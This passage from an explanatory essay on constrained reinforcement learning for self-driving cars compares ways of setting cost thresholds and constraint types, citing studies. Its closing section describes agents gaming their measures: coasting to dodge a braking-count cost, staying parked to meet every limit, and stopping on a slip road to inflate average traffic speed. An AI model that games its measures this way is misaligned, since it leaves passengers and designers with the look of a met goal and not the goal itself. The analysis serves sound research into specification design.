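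The learning algorithm also matters. In a preliminary test on one task, Spoor and colleagues found that soft actor-critic (SAC), which reuses old experience, gave a different trade-off between return and cost from PPO, the method they used elsewhere.

How strict a threshold is also depends on whether the reference and the new agent drive similar roads. If a reference brakes 12 times on a quiet route, so the threshold is 9, no agent can pass on a busy route where everyone brakes at least 15 times. If the designer measures the reference in a city and tests the new agent on a motorway, almost any agent will pass. Discounting makes this worse, because a reference that starts on an empty straight has a low discounted braking cost even if it brakes at every bend afterwards.

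### The same percentage for two costs

Le and colleagues used 75% for both braking and distance from the lane centre, but using the same percentage doesn't make the two limits equally strict.

Suppose the reference agent brakes 40 times, and 28 of those are unavoidable. Its distance cost is 100, of which 10 is unavoidable. If each threshold is 75% of the reference agent's cost, the new agent has to eliminate 10 of the 12 avoidable brakings, or 83%, but only 25 of the 90 avoidable units of distance cost, or 28%.

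What a percentage cut requires also depends on how the cost is calculated. If the cost is the number of seconds spent braking, a 25% cut means braking for a quarter less time. If the cost is squared deceleration, the car can brake for just as long and meet the same 25% cut by braking 13% more gently, since 0.87² is about 0.75.

Equal absolute limits have a similar problem. In *Adversarial Constrained Policy Optimization*, Ma, Ji and Gao (2024) trained a simulated four-legged robot under eight costs, each with a limit of 2. Only three were strongly related to the reward. The other five stayed near zero throughout training, so their limits had essentially no effect.

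### Why half?

Outside the racing study, the evidence on relative thresholds comes from simulated robots. Zhang, Vuong and Ross (2020) introduced FOCOPS in *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space*. The method finds the best small change to a policy within the cost limit, then trains the network to match the result. They tested it on six walking, running and swimming robots with speed limits. The cost at each step was the robot's speed, and the threshold was 50% of the cost of an unconstrained PPO agent after 1 million training samples.

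The same rule produced thresholds from 20.14 for a humanoid to 151.99 for HalfCheetah. If these totals are discounted at 0.99, as in the pseudocode, they allow average speeds of about 0.2 and 1.5 metres per second over a full-length episode. Part of the gap may reflect how well the reference agent had learned to move rather than how fast each robot can safely go. PPO with a Lagrange multiplier earned a reward of only 471 on the constrained humanoid task, against 4,530 for FOCOPS. PPO clearly struggled with this robot, so the reference agent may well have been falling over early when its cost was measured.

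Zhang and colleagues also tried thresholds of 25% and 75%, and FOCOPS learned to meet them as well. This is good evidence that the method can follow different limits, but it isn't a reason to prefer one of them. Percentages also suit this task unusually well, because a robot can always reduce its speed to zero, so m is zero and every percentage is feasible. On a winding road, some braking is unavoidable, so the lowest percentages are infeasible.

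Two studies on Safety Gym, OpenAI's set of robot navigation tasks, also used half. In these tasks, a robot gets a cost of 1 for each step with an unsafe event, such as touching an obstacle. Markowitz, Silverberg and Collins (2023), in *Handling Cost and Constraints with Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning*, say they chose half to make the agent account for safety without making the task impossible. All the methods they tested reached the target cost, so half was feasible. They don't report other fractions, so we can't tell whether a quarter would also have been feasible.

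Their reference was a fully trained agent that Ray and colleagues had reported in 2019. It used trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), an older learning method, and ignored costs. Using a published number lets other researchers apply the same limit. But the new method earned much more reward, even with half as much training data, so half of the TRPO agent's cost may not be half of what the new agent would incur without a constraint. As learning methods improve, "half" will mean something further from what a reader would assume.

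*Clipped-Objective Policy Gradients for Pessimistic Policy Optimization* (Markowitz and Staley, 2023) also sets the limit at half the cost of an unconstrained agent, without explaining why. Jared Markowitz co-wrote both studies, so their agreement probably reflects one group's habit more than independent support for 50%.

### Strictness as the slope of a curve

A more direct measure of a threshold's strictness is how much return the agent gives up to meet it. Spoor and colleagues measured this on eight robot tasks in a study revised in March 2026. For each task, they trained agents with 25 fixed penalty weights, from 0.1 to 10, and plotted average return against average cost. They also trained agents at two cost limits, using three methods of setting the multiplier for each. With ten seeds per configuration, this came to 2,480 training runs of 35 million steps each.

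The slope of the resulting curve is the extra return the agent can gain from one more unit of allowed cost. A threshold is strict where the curve is steep, because tightening it slightly reduces return a lot, whereas on a flat part the agent can cut its cost and lose almost no return.

The results for the four navigation tasks, with the ordinary multiplier update, show how much tasks can differ:

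| Task | Return at limit 10 | Return at limit 25 | Measured cost at each limit | Extra return per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal: reach a series of targets | 6.6 | 22.8 | 9.1 and 25.5 | 0.98 |
| PointCircle: circle within a boundary | 42.4 | 41.8 | 9.6 and 19.9 | −0.06 |
| PointButton: press the right buttons | 0.5 | 5.6 | 7.8 and 26.7 | 0.27 |
| PointPush: push a box to a target | 0.6 | 4.4 | 8.9 and 25.4 | 0.23 |

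Lowering the limit from 25 to 10 cuts the return by about 70% in PointGoal. In PointCircle it makes no clear difference, and the slightly negative slope is well within the variation between runs. The slopes in different rows aren't strictly comparable because each task has its own scale of return. PointButton has a much lower slope than PointGoal, for example, but its return falls by a larger percentage.

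Expressing a limit as a percentage of a reference agent's cost doesn't reliably show how strict it is. With the lightest penalties, costs were roughly 200 in PointCircle and 50 in PointGoal. A limit of 10 is therefore about 5% of the lightly penalised cost in PointCircle and about 20% in PointGoal, yet it does far more damage in PointGoal, where it looks four times as lenient.

When training finds the best policy, the Lagrange multiplier settles at the slope of the curve at the threshold, or at zero if the threshold isn't binding. In the earlier example, the multiplier hovered around 5 because the brisk style gained 5 units of progress over the gentle one for each extra unit of braking cost. A designer can therefore roughly estimate how strict a threshold is from the final multiplier, without training hundreds of agents.

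Spoor and colleagues rescaled the training signals so that a multiplier of 1 gives reward and cost equal influence, so their multipliers aren't slopes in the original units. They still show the same pattern, though. The best fixed weight in PointGoal rose from 2.31 at a limit of 25 to 4.67 at a limit of 10, while in PointCircle it rose only from 0.80 to 1.07. A large multiplier can also mean that the agent is slow to discover the right behaviour, as Roy and colleagues observed. Spoor and colleagues similarly distinguish a restrictive limit, which a steep slope indicates, from a task that is hard to learn.

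### How far can one trust the curve?

The true curve would show the highest return possible at each cost. Experiments show only what the agents learned, and some of those results can't be the best possible.

On Ant, a four-legged robot with a speed limit, raising the cost limit from 25 to 400 reduced the average return from 3,387 to 2,727. Every policy that meets the limit of 25 also meets the limit of 400, so loosening the limit can't lower the best possible return. The drop must come from training, and the standard deviation of 1,055 at the looser limit suggests that some runs went badly. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, the return was about 1,683 at both limits, although the cost rose from 25 to 358. A looser limit may still allow a higher return on Hopper, since agents with a fixed penalty weight averaged a return of 1,980 at a cost of 429.

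Hopper's curve also has an odd shape. It is steep up to a cost of about 25, flatter up to about 300, and then steep again. The curve of best possible returns can't have this shape if the agent may choose between policies at random, because mixing a policy from the start of the flatter stretch with one from well beyond its end would give a higher return at the costs in between. So the agents in the middle probably didn't reach the highest return possible at their costs.

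Spoor and colleagues describe the PointCircle curve as steep below a cost of about 20. That fits poorly with their own table, in which agents with costs of 4 or 5 had returns of 41 to 45. The steep part may lie at even lower costs, or smoothing may have shifted it. They report that smoothing caused other discrepancies between the curves and the table.

None of this undermines the main finding, since the difference in PointGoal is far larger than the variation between runs. But two thresholds aren't enough to map a curve, and a flat stretch may reflect poor training.

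### Changing the threshold during training

A threshold can be feasible but too strict to learn under. *Relaxed Exploration Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Shperberg, Liu and Stone, 2024) demonstrates this with a small grid game. An agent has to cross a river five squares wide to reach its goal, and may step on at most five river squares. Walking straight across uses all five and stays within the limit. But two standard methods, CPO and PPO with a Lagrange multiplier, both learned to stay at the starting square. An untrained agent that wanders in the river reaches the limit long before it reaches the goal, so the agents probably learned to avoid the water before they learned that the goal was on the other side.

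Starting with a loose limit and tightening it during training solved the problem. The simplest schedule is a straight line:

limit = p × final limit + (1 − p) × starting limit,

where p is the fraction of training completed. If the starting limit is 40 and the final limit is 10, the limit halfway through is 25.

Such schedules can also do harm. In a second grid, the strict limit allowed the agent to step on only one river square, and the correct route went around the water. Agents trained at this limit from the start found that route. Agents on fixed schedules learned to cross the river while the limit still allowed it, and kept crossing after the limit tightened.

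Shperberg and colleagues therefore also tried a schedule that depends on the agent's performance. Once the average reward and cost have stopped changing much, the program checks whether the agent meets the current cost limit. If it does, the program moves the limit closer to the final one. If it doesn't, the program adds randomness to the agent's actions to help it find better behavior. With this schedule, the agent solved the second grid, where the fixed schedules had failed.

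They then tested the schedules on three Safety Gym tasks with a car-like robot, using loose limits for the first 95% of training and the full limit for the rest. Compared with PPO at a constant limit, the responsive schedule raised returns by 40% to 900%, depending on the task. With CPO the gains were 15% to 80%, but CPO often broke the final limit, with or without a schedule. Each result is an average over five runs. The 900% gain is probably due as much to PPO's poor performance at the constant limit as to the schedule.

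Ma and colleagues adapt the limit differently. Their method alternates between raising the reward under the current cost limit and lowering the cost without giving up that reward. If it settles at the wrong cost, a further step moves the limit towards the one the designer wants. On the four-legged robot, this method reached a final reward of 0.93, compared with 0.86 for a preset schedule and 0.85 for constant limits. All the agents met their limits. The preset schedule therefore helped very little here, unlike in Shperberg and colleagues' results. Its reward also dropped as the limits tightened.

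The adaptive method had less success on PointCircle. It ended with a return of 27 and a cost of 1.1, against a limit of 25, while CPO reached a return of 33 at a cost of 13. We can learn almost nothing about whether 25 was a sensible limit from an agent that stayed so far below it.

Tightening the threshold gradually seems worth trying when an agent learns to park a simulated car, but it doesn't determine what the final threshold should be. It may also make the reference agent less important. Shperberg and colleagues suggest running the agent for a few episodes without strict limits and using its cost as the starting limit. A poor reference then affects how training begins, while the designer chooses the final limit on other grounds.

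### Estimating a threshold from data

All these methods assume that the designer knows the final threshold. *Ensuring Safety in an Uncertain Environment* (Zuo and He, 2025) considers an agent that doesn't know it. One example is an autonomous car that travels to a country with very different traffic laws.

In this model, the agent receives a noisy sample of the threshold each time it takes an action in a state. It averages the samples from recent episodes and calculates a margin of error, which shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so four times as many samples halve it. The agent can then cautiously assume that the true threshold is at the strict end of the range, or optimistically assume that it is at the lenient end. The thresholds here are minimums, such as a required amount of safe behaviour, so the cautious version adds the margin to the average. For a maximum, such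 as a limit on braking, it would subtract the margin.

Zuo and He prove that the total shortfall in reward and total constraint violation both grow roughly with the square root of the number of episodes, so their averages per episode shrink towards zero. They shrink about as fast as they would if the thresholds were known.

The margin of error shrinks slowly as samples accumulate. In a small problem with 100 states, 10 actions, 10 steps per episode, two constraints and 10,000 episodes, the paper's formula requires about 88 samples of the same action in the same state before it rules anything out at 95% confidence. Reducing the margin to a tenth of the full range takes nearly 9,000. A car's cameras almost never produce the same state twice, so a real system would have to pool data from similar situations.

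The average can also be slow to reflect a change in the rules. If it always covers the most recent half of the agent's episodes and the rules change at episode 10,000, it will include some samples from before the change until episode 20,000.

The larger obstacle is finding a source for the samples. A car can read the speed limit from a road sign, but it can't detect anything on the road that shows how much hard braking its passengers will accept. The method can estimate a standard that someone else supplies, so someone still has to choose the threshold. Inferring thresholds from demonstrations of human driving is a separate approach.

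### A human driver as the reference

A designer could measure how often human drivers brake hard or follow too closely, and use that rate as the threshold. Unlike a trained agent's behavior, human driving doesn't depend on the designer's reward function or random seed. People also know roughly what it's like to ride with a human driver, so "no more hard stops than a good taxi driver" is more meaningful to a passenger than "75% of a DDQN agent's braking".

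The designer still has to decide which humans to measure. If the threshold is the median driver's rate of hard braking, half of all drivers would fail it. If it's the average crash rate, drunk and exhausted drivers raise the average and make the threshold more lenient. The choice of roads also matters, since the human drivers that Canevaro and colleagues studied on crowded streets scored poorly under nuPlan's limits.

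British law uses a stricter reference than the average driver. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 calls for safety principles that aim for safety at least equal to that of careful and competent human drivers. This standard excludes the worst drivers from the comparison, but it doesn't provide a number to use in a constraint.

UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, is one source of numbers for a threshold. The version adopted in 2020 includes guidance based on a simulated attentive driver. After recognising a danger, such as another car cutting in, this driver takes 0.75 seconds to start braking and then brakes at up to 0.774 g, or about 7.6 m/s². If the simulated driver would avoid the collision, the automated car should too.

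This test applies to individual situations, whereas a cumulative cost is summed over a whole drive. A designer could connect the two by using an indicator cost of 1 for each collision that the simulated driver would have avoided and setting the threshold to zero. The same driver would be a poor reference for smoothness because it brakes at nearly twice nuPlan's comfort limit in emergencies. Safe driving and smooth driving therefore need different human references, or at least measurements from different situations.

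### The case for and against a relative threshold

The main argument for a relative threshold is that a designer who knows nothing about a task can train one agent, take a fraction of its cost, and usually get a limit that is both binding and attainable. With α = 1, the limit is guaranteed to be attainable on the same roads, because the reference agent itself meets it. The rule also adapts to tasks with very different scales, as it did for the six robots in the FOCOPS study. An agent that meets a 75% threshold has also demonstrably improved on the reference for that cost, and if its return is similar, it did so with little loss of performance.

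An absolute threshold can be just as arbitrary as a round percentage. Ma and colleagues used a cost limit of 25 for all four of their navigation tasks, and Spoor and colleagues complain that researchers often pick limits without considering how restrictive they are.

A relative threshold carries over the reference agent's flaws. If the reference causes four collisions in 1,000 drives, a threshold of 75% of that rate permits three, which is still unsafe. A researcher who wants a new method to look good also has an incentive to choose a poor reference, because the threshold will be easier to meet and the improvement will look larger.

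An absolute rate avoids this because it means the same thing whichever agent the designer trained first. Girgis and colleagues required their driving model to avoid causing collisions in 99% of cases. That rate is plainly too low for a car on a public road, but we can judge it by what driving requires, without knowing how a reference agent performed. However, an absolute rate may be unattainable, and the designer may find this out only after a lot of training.

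Whether a relative threshold is good enough depends mostly on its purpose. Researchers comparing two learning methods need to hold both to the same binding limit, and half of a published agent's cost works reasonably well for this. But a relative threshold isn't enough to decide whether a car may carry passengers, because no fraction of an arbitrary agent's cost establishes what is acceptable.

A designer can use percentage reductions to search for an absolute limit. In the braking example, the first reference agent brakes 40 times, so a 25% reduction limits the next agent to 30. If each agent just meets its limit and becomes the new reference, the limits that follow are 22.5, about 17, about 13 and then 9.5, which is infeasible. After five rounds, the designer knows that the lowest attainable braking count is probably between 9.5 and 13, and how each reduction affected the car's progress.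 The designer can then choose an absolute limit with a fair idea of how much progress the car will lose.

### What a study should report

The threshold is often most useful when stated as a rate. Readers learn far more from "The agent may brake in 15% of steps, against 20% for the reference" than from "75%". The report should also give the discount factor, the length of a step and the length of a drive, because the same total can correspond to very different rates.

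A reader needs to know the reference agent's learning algorithm, its reward, the amount of training and the roads on which its cost was measured. That cost should be averaged over several seeds and reported with its spread. If it varies by 30% between runs, so does the threshold, and the difference between a threshold at 70% of the reference agent's cost and one at 80% is meaningless.

Readers need to see at least part of the curve to judge how strict a threshold is. Spoor and colleagues recommend testing each task at two or more limits, one where the curve is steep and one where it is flatter. They suggest 15 and 40 for PointGoal, and 20 and 150 for PointCircle. For driving, a sensible minimum would be to report three or four thresholds and the lowest cost that any agent reached while completing its trips. Reporting the final multiplier for each cost takes one line and shows which limits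 were binding.

Finally, studies should report the measured cost and the number of runs that met the limit. When Spoor and colleagues used a PID controller to set the multiplier in PointGoal, the average cost was 27 against a limit of 10, so that agent's high return isn't evidence of what return is possible within the limit. Some agents can also exceed the limit when the average is below it. In PointCircle, with the ordinary update and a limit of 25, the average cost was 19.9 and the standard deviation was 7.7. If the costs follow a bell curve, about a quarter of the trained agents were over the limit.

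## What does a threshold on average cost leave unprotected?

Suppose two agents each complete 1,000 drives. The first has a cost of 0.03 on every drive. The second has a cost of 30 on one drive and no cost on the other 999. Both average 0.03, so any threshold on the average passes both agents or fails both. If the cost is how many metres the car falls short of a safe following distance, the first agent comes 3 centimetres too close on every drive, and the second comes 30 metres too close on one. The cost function correctly records this difference, which is lost only when the designer averages the costs across drives.

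The average does put some limit on rare disasters. Since these costs are never negative, an average of 0.03 means that at most one drive in 1,000 can have a cost of 30 or more, and the second agent is exactly at that limit. A threshold of zero leaves no such gap, because the average can be zero only if practically every drive has a cost of zero, but few designers can set the threshold that low and still get a car that moves.

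Costs in realistic simulations are very uneven. *Learning Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using Predictive Safety Representations* (Keswani and Bhattacharyya, 2025) tested ten agents on 1,000 traffic scenarios recorded by the driverless-car company Waymo, with a cost of 2 for a crash and 2 for leaving the road. For every agent, the standard deviation of the cost was three to five times the average. An agent trained with PPO and a Lagrange multiplier, for example, had an average cost of 2.03 and a standard deviation of 8.03. One distribution that would give roughly these figures is 78% of drives with a cost of 0, 18% with a cost of 2 and 4% with a cost of 40. That 4% would account for about four-fifths of the total cost.

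### Late events, mixed policies and short drives

Discounting gives late crashes very little weight, just as it does late braking. With a discount factor of 0.95, an event at step 100 counts for 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, of the same event at the start. If a collision has a cost of 1 and the threshold is 0.001, the constraint allows a collision at the start in 0.1% of drives, or at step 100 in 17% of them. At ten steps a second, step 100 is ten seconds into the drive. A discount factor of 0.99 raises the weight at step 100 to 37%, but a collision one minute into the drive still counts for only 0.2%.

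A designer can avoid this by not discounting the cost, or by measuring future cost from points throughout the drive, not just from the start. The Lagrangian agent that Li and colleagues trained as a baseline takes the second approach, comparing the threshold with the predicted future cost from situations sampled from stored experience. It still averages over those situations, so many easy ones can offset a dangerous one.

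Averaging over a mixture of policies causes a similar problem. Suppose an agent picks one of 20 policies at random before each drive. Nineteen never crash and one crashes in 2% of drives, so the mixture crashes in 0.1% of drives and meets a 0.1% threshold. A passenger whose drive uses the bad policy faces 20 times the permitted risk. The racing study avoided this because nearly all its policies met both limits individually, though the threshold on the mixture didn't guarantee that they would.

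A drive that ends early can also have a lower total cost. Suppose an agent's headway is too short in 1% of steps, at a cost of 1 each time. Over 1,000 steps, its total cost is about 10. If it crashes at step 200 and the crash costs 1, the total is about 3. Giving crashes their own threshold only partly solves this, because the headway total still falls from about 10 to 2. The designer can divide each total by the distance covered, or add a cost for the steps missed in an unfinished drive.

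### A limit in every situation

Zhou, Booher and colleagues (2024), in *Uniformly Safe RL with Objective Suppression for Multi-Constraint Safety-Critical Applications*, argue that limiting only the average permits dangerous behaviour in situations the agent rarely meets. They replace the single limit with one for every situation:

maximise J_R(π), subject to Q_C(s, a) ≤ ε for every state s and action a that can occur under π.

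Q_C(s, a) is the expected discounted cost of taking action a in state s and then following the policy, and ε is the threshold. An unusual junction now has the same limit as an empty road, however rarely the car reaches it. The limit also applies again when the car is close to a late event, so discounting no longer reduces that event's cost as much.

The limit still permits some risk. With ε = 0.05 and a discount factor of 0.99, a constant crash risk of about 0.05% per step satisfies the limit everywhere. Over 250 steps, that adds up to about a 12% chance of a crash.

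A stricter version allows no violation at any step. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, write it as

h(s_t) ≤ 0 at every step t, from every starting state,

where h is positive whenever the state is unsafe. For following distance, h could be the minimum safe gap minus the actual gap.

Zhou and colleagues prefer to limit expected future cost, and illustrate why with two cars meeting in a narrow corridor. Entering is riskier than waiting because the other driver may not give way. A rule that classes the corridor as unsafe keeps the agent out, whereas a limit on expected cost lets it enter if it has learned to negotiate safely. The weakness of limiting expected cost is that the agent has to predict the other driver well.

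Both versions require the designer to set a limit that the agent can always meet. If another car cuts in so sharply that no action meets the limit, the whole problem is infeasible, even if this happens only once in a million steps. Zhang and colleagues set their limit on discounted future cost at 0.1 instead of zero to keep agents from becoming too cautious.

Constraints on each state are harder to learn under than a limit on average cost. Each state needs its own Lagrange multiplier, and a car can be in infinitely many states, so a neural network has to estimate the multipliers. Raising the penalty near an obstacle can also raise it in safe places nearby. As the policy changes and visits different states, further training can overwrite penalties that are still needed.

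Zhang and colleagues made two changes to stabilise training. They added a penalty that grows with the square of the violation, so the policy responds before the multiplier has caught up. They also trained the network to match a calculated target,

new λ(s) = max(0, λ(s) + ρ × excess cost from s),

where ρ sets the strength of the correction. With ρ = 5, an excess of 0.2 raises a multiplier from 1 to 2. On eight tasks with simulated robots, not road cars, this gave the best overall balance of return and cost among the methods they compared. The learned multipliers also made physical sense. At higher speeds they rose around obstacles, where the robot needed more room to brake.

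A designer can instead limit the worst step of each drive. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Epigraph Form Reinforcement Learning-based Safe Trajectory Tracking Control*, do this for connected cars that have to follow a planned path without hitting anything. They point out that when the Lagrangian counts only violations, a multiplier can rise but never fall, and large multipliers destabilise training. They give the car a budget z for its total tracking error and train the policy to minimise

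max(worst safety violation, total tracking error − z).

While the car is driving, the method searches for the smallest budget at which the predicted worst violation stays below zero by a small margin. This avoids multipliers, but the margin is only as reliable as the network that predicts the violation.

### A limit on the worst drives

A chance constraint limits how often a drive may go badly:

P(total cost of a drive > b) ≤ δ.

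The designer chooses b, the cost above which a drive is unacceptable, and δ, the largest acceptable share of such drives. This requirement limits the average of an indicator that is 1 when a drive's total cost exceeds b and 0 otherwise, so the ordinary Lagrangian method still applies. The agent needs access to its cost so far, because the same small fault may leave the total below b early in a drive but push it past b later. Once the total has passed b, further cost has no effect on the constraint.

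Conditional value at risk (CVaR) takes severity into account. It is the average cost of the worst fraction β of drives:

CVaR_β = (1/β) × the integral of q(τ) from τ = 1 − β to 1,

where q(τ) is the cost that a fraction τ of drives don't exceed. The designer sets β and a threshold for CVaR. Any policy that meets the threshold also meets a chance constraint, since at most a fraction β of its drives can cost more than the threshold.

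For the two agents at the start of this section, these measures give:

| Measure | 0.03 on every drive | 30 on one drive in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Share of drives costing more than 1 | 0% | 0.1% |
| Average of the worst 1% | 0.03 | 3 |
| Worst drive | 0.03 | 30 |

Both agents would still satisfy a chance constraint with b = 1 and δ = 1%, so δ has to be smaller than the rate of the event the designer is worried about. The second agent would violate a CVaR limit of 1 on the worst 1% of drives. But CVaR is hard to estimate from this data, because only ten of the 1,000 drives contribute directly to the estimate, and the result changes a lot if the one bad drive does not occur.

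### Safer driving for less progress

Zhou and colleagues approximate their limit with Objective Suppression, which reduces the influence of the reward wherever the agent predicts danger. The reward's weight is exp(−κ × predicted cost), and the weight on each cost grows with the predicted value of that cost. With κ = 3, one cost and a base weight of 1, a predicted cost of 0.1 leaves the reward with 74% of its normal weight. A predicted cost of 1 leaves it with 5%, and the penalty relative to the reward is about 150 times as large as at 0.1. The method avoids training a multiplier network, but its derivation assumes that ε is small and then drops it. Training never compares the cost with a threshold, so the designer has to tune κ and the base weights instead.

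They combined this with Recovery RL, in which a second policy takes over when the predicted risk is too high. The test used Safe Bench, a set of dangerous scenarios in a driving simulator, with 50 drives per method and three training runs:

| Method | Reward, mainly for progress | Collisions per drive | Lane violations per drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalties | 159 | 0.55 | 63 |
| Recovery RL | 125 | 0.24 | 33 |
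| Recovery RL with Objective Suppression | 83 | 0.078 | 13 |

The new method cut collisions by two-thirds and reward by one-third compared with Recovery RL alone. Zhou and colleagues call the loss of reward "small", which seems to understate it. Collisions per unit of reward fell by about half. Drives ending early probably don't explain the fall in lane violations, because a collision ends the drive and this agent had the fewest collisions.

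Several of the authors work at Nuro, a driverless-vehicle company, and they tested a variant on its driving data. The variant travelled farther than Recovery RL alone, with a 2% better collision rate and a 38% improvement in harsh braking. They report that its performance on real vehicles mirrored its performance in simulation, but give no figures for the fleet.

Hu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Long and Short-Term Constraints Driven Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, keep the average and add a check on the immediate future:

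J_C(π) ≤ b and B(next 5 states) ≤ 0.

B is a network trained to output a positive number if any of the five states is unsafe under rules on speed, time to collision and heading. Each constraint has its own multiplier. Hu and colleagues trained agents on 20 simulated road maps and tested them on 20 new ones, with a cost of 1 for hitting something or leaving the lane.

Ordinary PPO reached the destination in 71% of drives at an average cost of 15.25. Limiting only the average cost reduced it to 2.56 but also reduced arrivals to 63%. With both constraints, the agent arrived in 91% of drives at an average cost of 1.31. Hu and colleagues don't compare average speeds, so this agent may have driven more slowly.

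In Hu and colleagues' roundabout tests, a rival method may have had a lower cost than the new agent partly because its drives ended early. The rival's cost was 0.60, against 0.88 for the new agent, but it arrived in only 72% of drives, against 94%. Leaving the lane ends a drive in this set-up, and Hu and colleagues say the rival often left the lane to avoid other cars. Dividing cost by the share of completed drives gives 0.94 for the new agent and 0.83 for the rival, a much smaller gap.

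*Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Leng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes agents trained to cross junctions without traffic lights. It sets a limit of 0.05 on the predicted future cost of each action in each state. The cost rises when the predicted paths of two cars overlap, with each car drawn 20% to 50% larger to allow for error. If an action exceeds the limit, the program adjusts the steering and acceleration in small steps until the predicted cost is low enough or it has taken 50 steps.

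In 500 test drives for each of three manoeuvres, the agent collided in 1.6% of drives, against 12.6% for SAC with a Lagrange multiplier. Its average speed was about 10% lower, at 8.37 m/s instead of 9.28. But the agent also had an attention network, which helps it focus on the vehicles that matter. That network alone cut collisions from 15.2% with plain SAC to 4.3%. Adding the risk limit and action correction cut them to 1.6% and reduced speed by about 2%, from 8.52 to 8.37 m/s. These two safety measures therefore account for only a minority of the total reduction in collisions.

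Li and colleagues, several of whom also worked on that study, later tried a tail measure at similar junctions. Their agent maximises the average of the worst 25% of predicted returns, which include a penalty for collisions, but has no CVaR limit on cost. Five networks each estimate the full distribution of returns. A safety filter then changes any action that would bring the car too close to something, and it becomes stricter when the estimates are uncertain.

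| Method | Reached the goal | Violations | Froze | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, no constraint | 75.4% | 21.1% | 3.5% | 8.5 m/s |
| Average cost, one multiplier | 74.5% | 12.4% | 13.1% | 7.6 m/s |
| A multiplier for each state | 64.4% | 13.6% | 22.1% | 6.6 m/s |
| Worst 25% of returns, no filter | 89.4% | 10.1% | 0.1% | 7.8 m/s |
| Filter of fixed strictness | 9.2% | 4.6% | 86.2% | 3.8 m/s |
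| Worst 25% of returns, adaptive filter | 92.3% | 4.5% | 3.2% | 7.3 m/s |

The full method cut violations by nearly four-fifths compared with plain SAC, and drove 14% more slowly. The fixed filter had almost the same violation rate as the full method, but only because the car hardly moved. State-dependent multipliers did no better than a single multiplier in this experiment. Results varied a lot between runs, so this isn't strong evidence against state-dependent multipliers, but it is consistent with the training problems that Zhang and colleagues describe.

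The choice of β also matters. Li and colleagues tried values from 0.1 to 1, where 1 is the ordinary average. Violations were more common at 1, while very small values made the agent treat normal traffic as hazardous and stop. Their compromise of 0.25 covers a far larger share of outcomes than the one-in-1,000 event that motivates tail measures.

Keswani and Bhattacharyya kept the limit on average cost but added a separate network that predicts how many steps remain before the next violation, up to 60 steps ahead. The policy receives this prediction as an extra input. They tried this with five learning methods. On the Waymo scenarios, it reduced the cost of PPO with a Lagrange multiplier from 2.03 to 1.54 and raised the success rate, the share of destinations reached, from 81% to 90%. With constrained policy optimisation, the cost fell from 2.00 to 1.52, but the success rate also fell, from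 88% to 82%.

Results on nuPlan scenarios were more mixed. With the predictions, the PPO agent's cost fell from 1.57 to 1.15, but the agent reached 66% of destinations instead of 72%. For an agent that used a PID controller to adjust its multiplier, the success rate rose from 52% to 71%, but the cost more than doubled, from 2.49 to 5.17. Better predictions can evidently make an agent bolder as well as safer. They also leave the constraint on average cost unchanged, and on the Waymo scenarios costs were just as uneven with the predictions as without them.

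### Where an average is enough

Comfort is the requirement that a threshold on average cost suits best. A passenger who accepts one hard stop per 50 kilometres doesn't need a limit at every step, which would rule out hard braking even in an emergency. Some passengers may also prefer one rough ride to constant slight jerkiness, so the agent with a cost of 0.03 on every drive isn't clearly better for comfort.

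Averages are also much easier to work with. Every drive contributes to an average, so 1,000 drives provide 1,000 data points. Collecting that many from only the worst 1% of drives would take 100,000 drives. An average constraint also needs only one multiplier per cost, and a single situation in which the limit can't be met doesn't make the whole problem infeasible.

A designer could start by setting separate average thresholds for junctions, motorways and driving at night, so that low cost in one category can't offset high cost in another. This needs only one multiplier per category, but costs are still averaged within each category. Collisions with people probably justify the extra difficulty of a tail or state-wise limit, because smooth drives can't make up for even one collision.

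## How can an agent meet every threshold and still drive badly?

Even a limit on every step applies only to what the cost functions measure, so an agent can stay within all its thresholds and still drive badly. One way is gaming, where the agent lowers a measured cost without meeting the requirement it stands for, as when a car swerves to avoid a cost on braking. The other is omission, where no cost measures the requirement, as when a car tailgates and the designer never wrote a cost for following distance.

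Designers can fix gaming by improving the measure the agent exploits, and omissions by adding a measure for whatever was left out. Tightening the existing thresholds does neither and can make gaming worse.

### What a braking count lets through

The racing study's braking cost shows how an agent could game a cost. Le and colleagues didn't report whether their agent did this, so the following is reasoning about how it could happen.

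Suppose an electric car slows at 2 m/s² when the driver lifts off the accelerator. To get from 15 to 5 m/s, the agent can lift off and wait five seconds. This counts as zero braking steps, compared with 55 for the gentle stop described earlier. If the deceleration builds up within a tenth of a second, the jerk is 20 m/s³, five times that of the gentle stop. The passengers lurch forward, but the cost function assigns no penalty.

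The agent can also avoid slowing down by taking bends faster or swerving round a slow car instead of braking behind it. The racing study's second cost, distance from the lane centre, would penalise a wide swerve but barely penalise a quick flick of the wheel within the lane.

A tighter threshold makes these substitutes more attractive. An agent allowed to brake 30 times on a track can brake wherever that is the best response. With a limit of 12, it has to replace 18 of those with something else, and the Lagrange multiplier rises until avoiding the brake outweighs a large loss of progress. A cost on deceleration from any cause would remove the reward for abrupt coasting, and a cost on lateral acceleration would do the same for taking bends fast and swerving.

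### The parked car

An agent that keeps the car parked meets every threshold on bad events, even a threshold of zero at every step, so only the objective gives it an incentive to drive.

An experiment with rewards shows the same dependence. *Zero-Human Demonstration End-to-end Autonomous Driving with Trajectory Scorer* (2025) trained a planner on different parts of NAVSIM's second overall score. With only the safety terms, the planner scored 98.6 out of 100 for avoiding at-fault collisions, but it made little progress and its overall score was 72.0. Adding a reward for progress raised the overall score to 82.4 and left the collision score almost unchanged at 98.4. That version still had no comfort terms and scored only 49.8 for consistency between successive plans.

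The objective itself can reward parking. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) introduced a simulated motorway junction to study flawed rewards. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) describes an agent there whose objective was the average speed of all the cars, although the designer wanted a short average journey time. The agent's car stops on the slip road and never moves again. The cars behind it wait forever, but traffic on the motorway stays fast because it doesn't have to make room for anyone. With invented numbers, nine cars at 30 m/s and one at zero average 27 m/s, which is higher than the average if all ten slow to 24 m/s so that one can merge.

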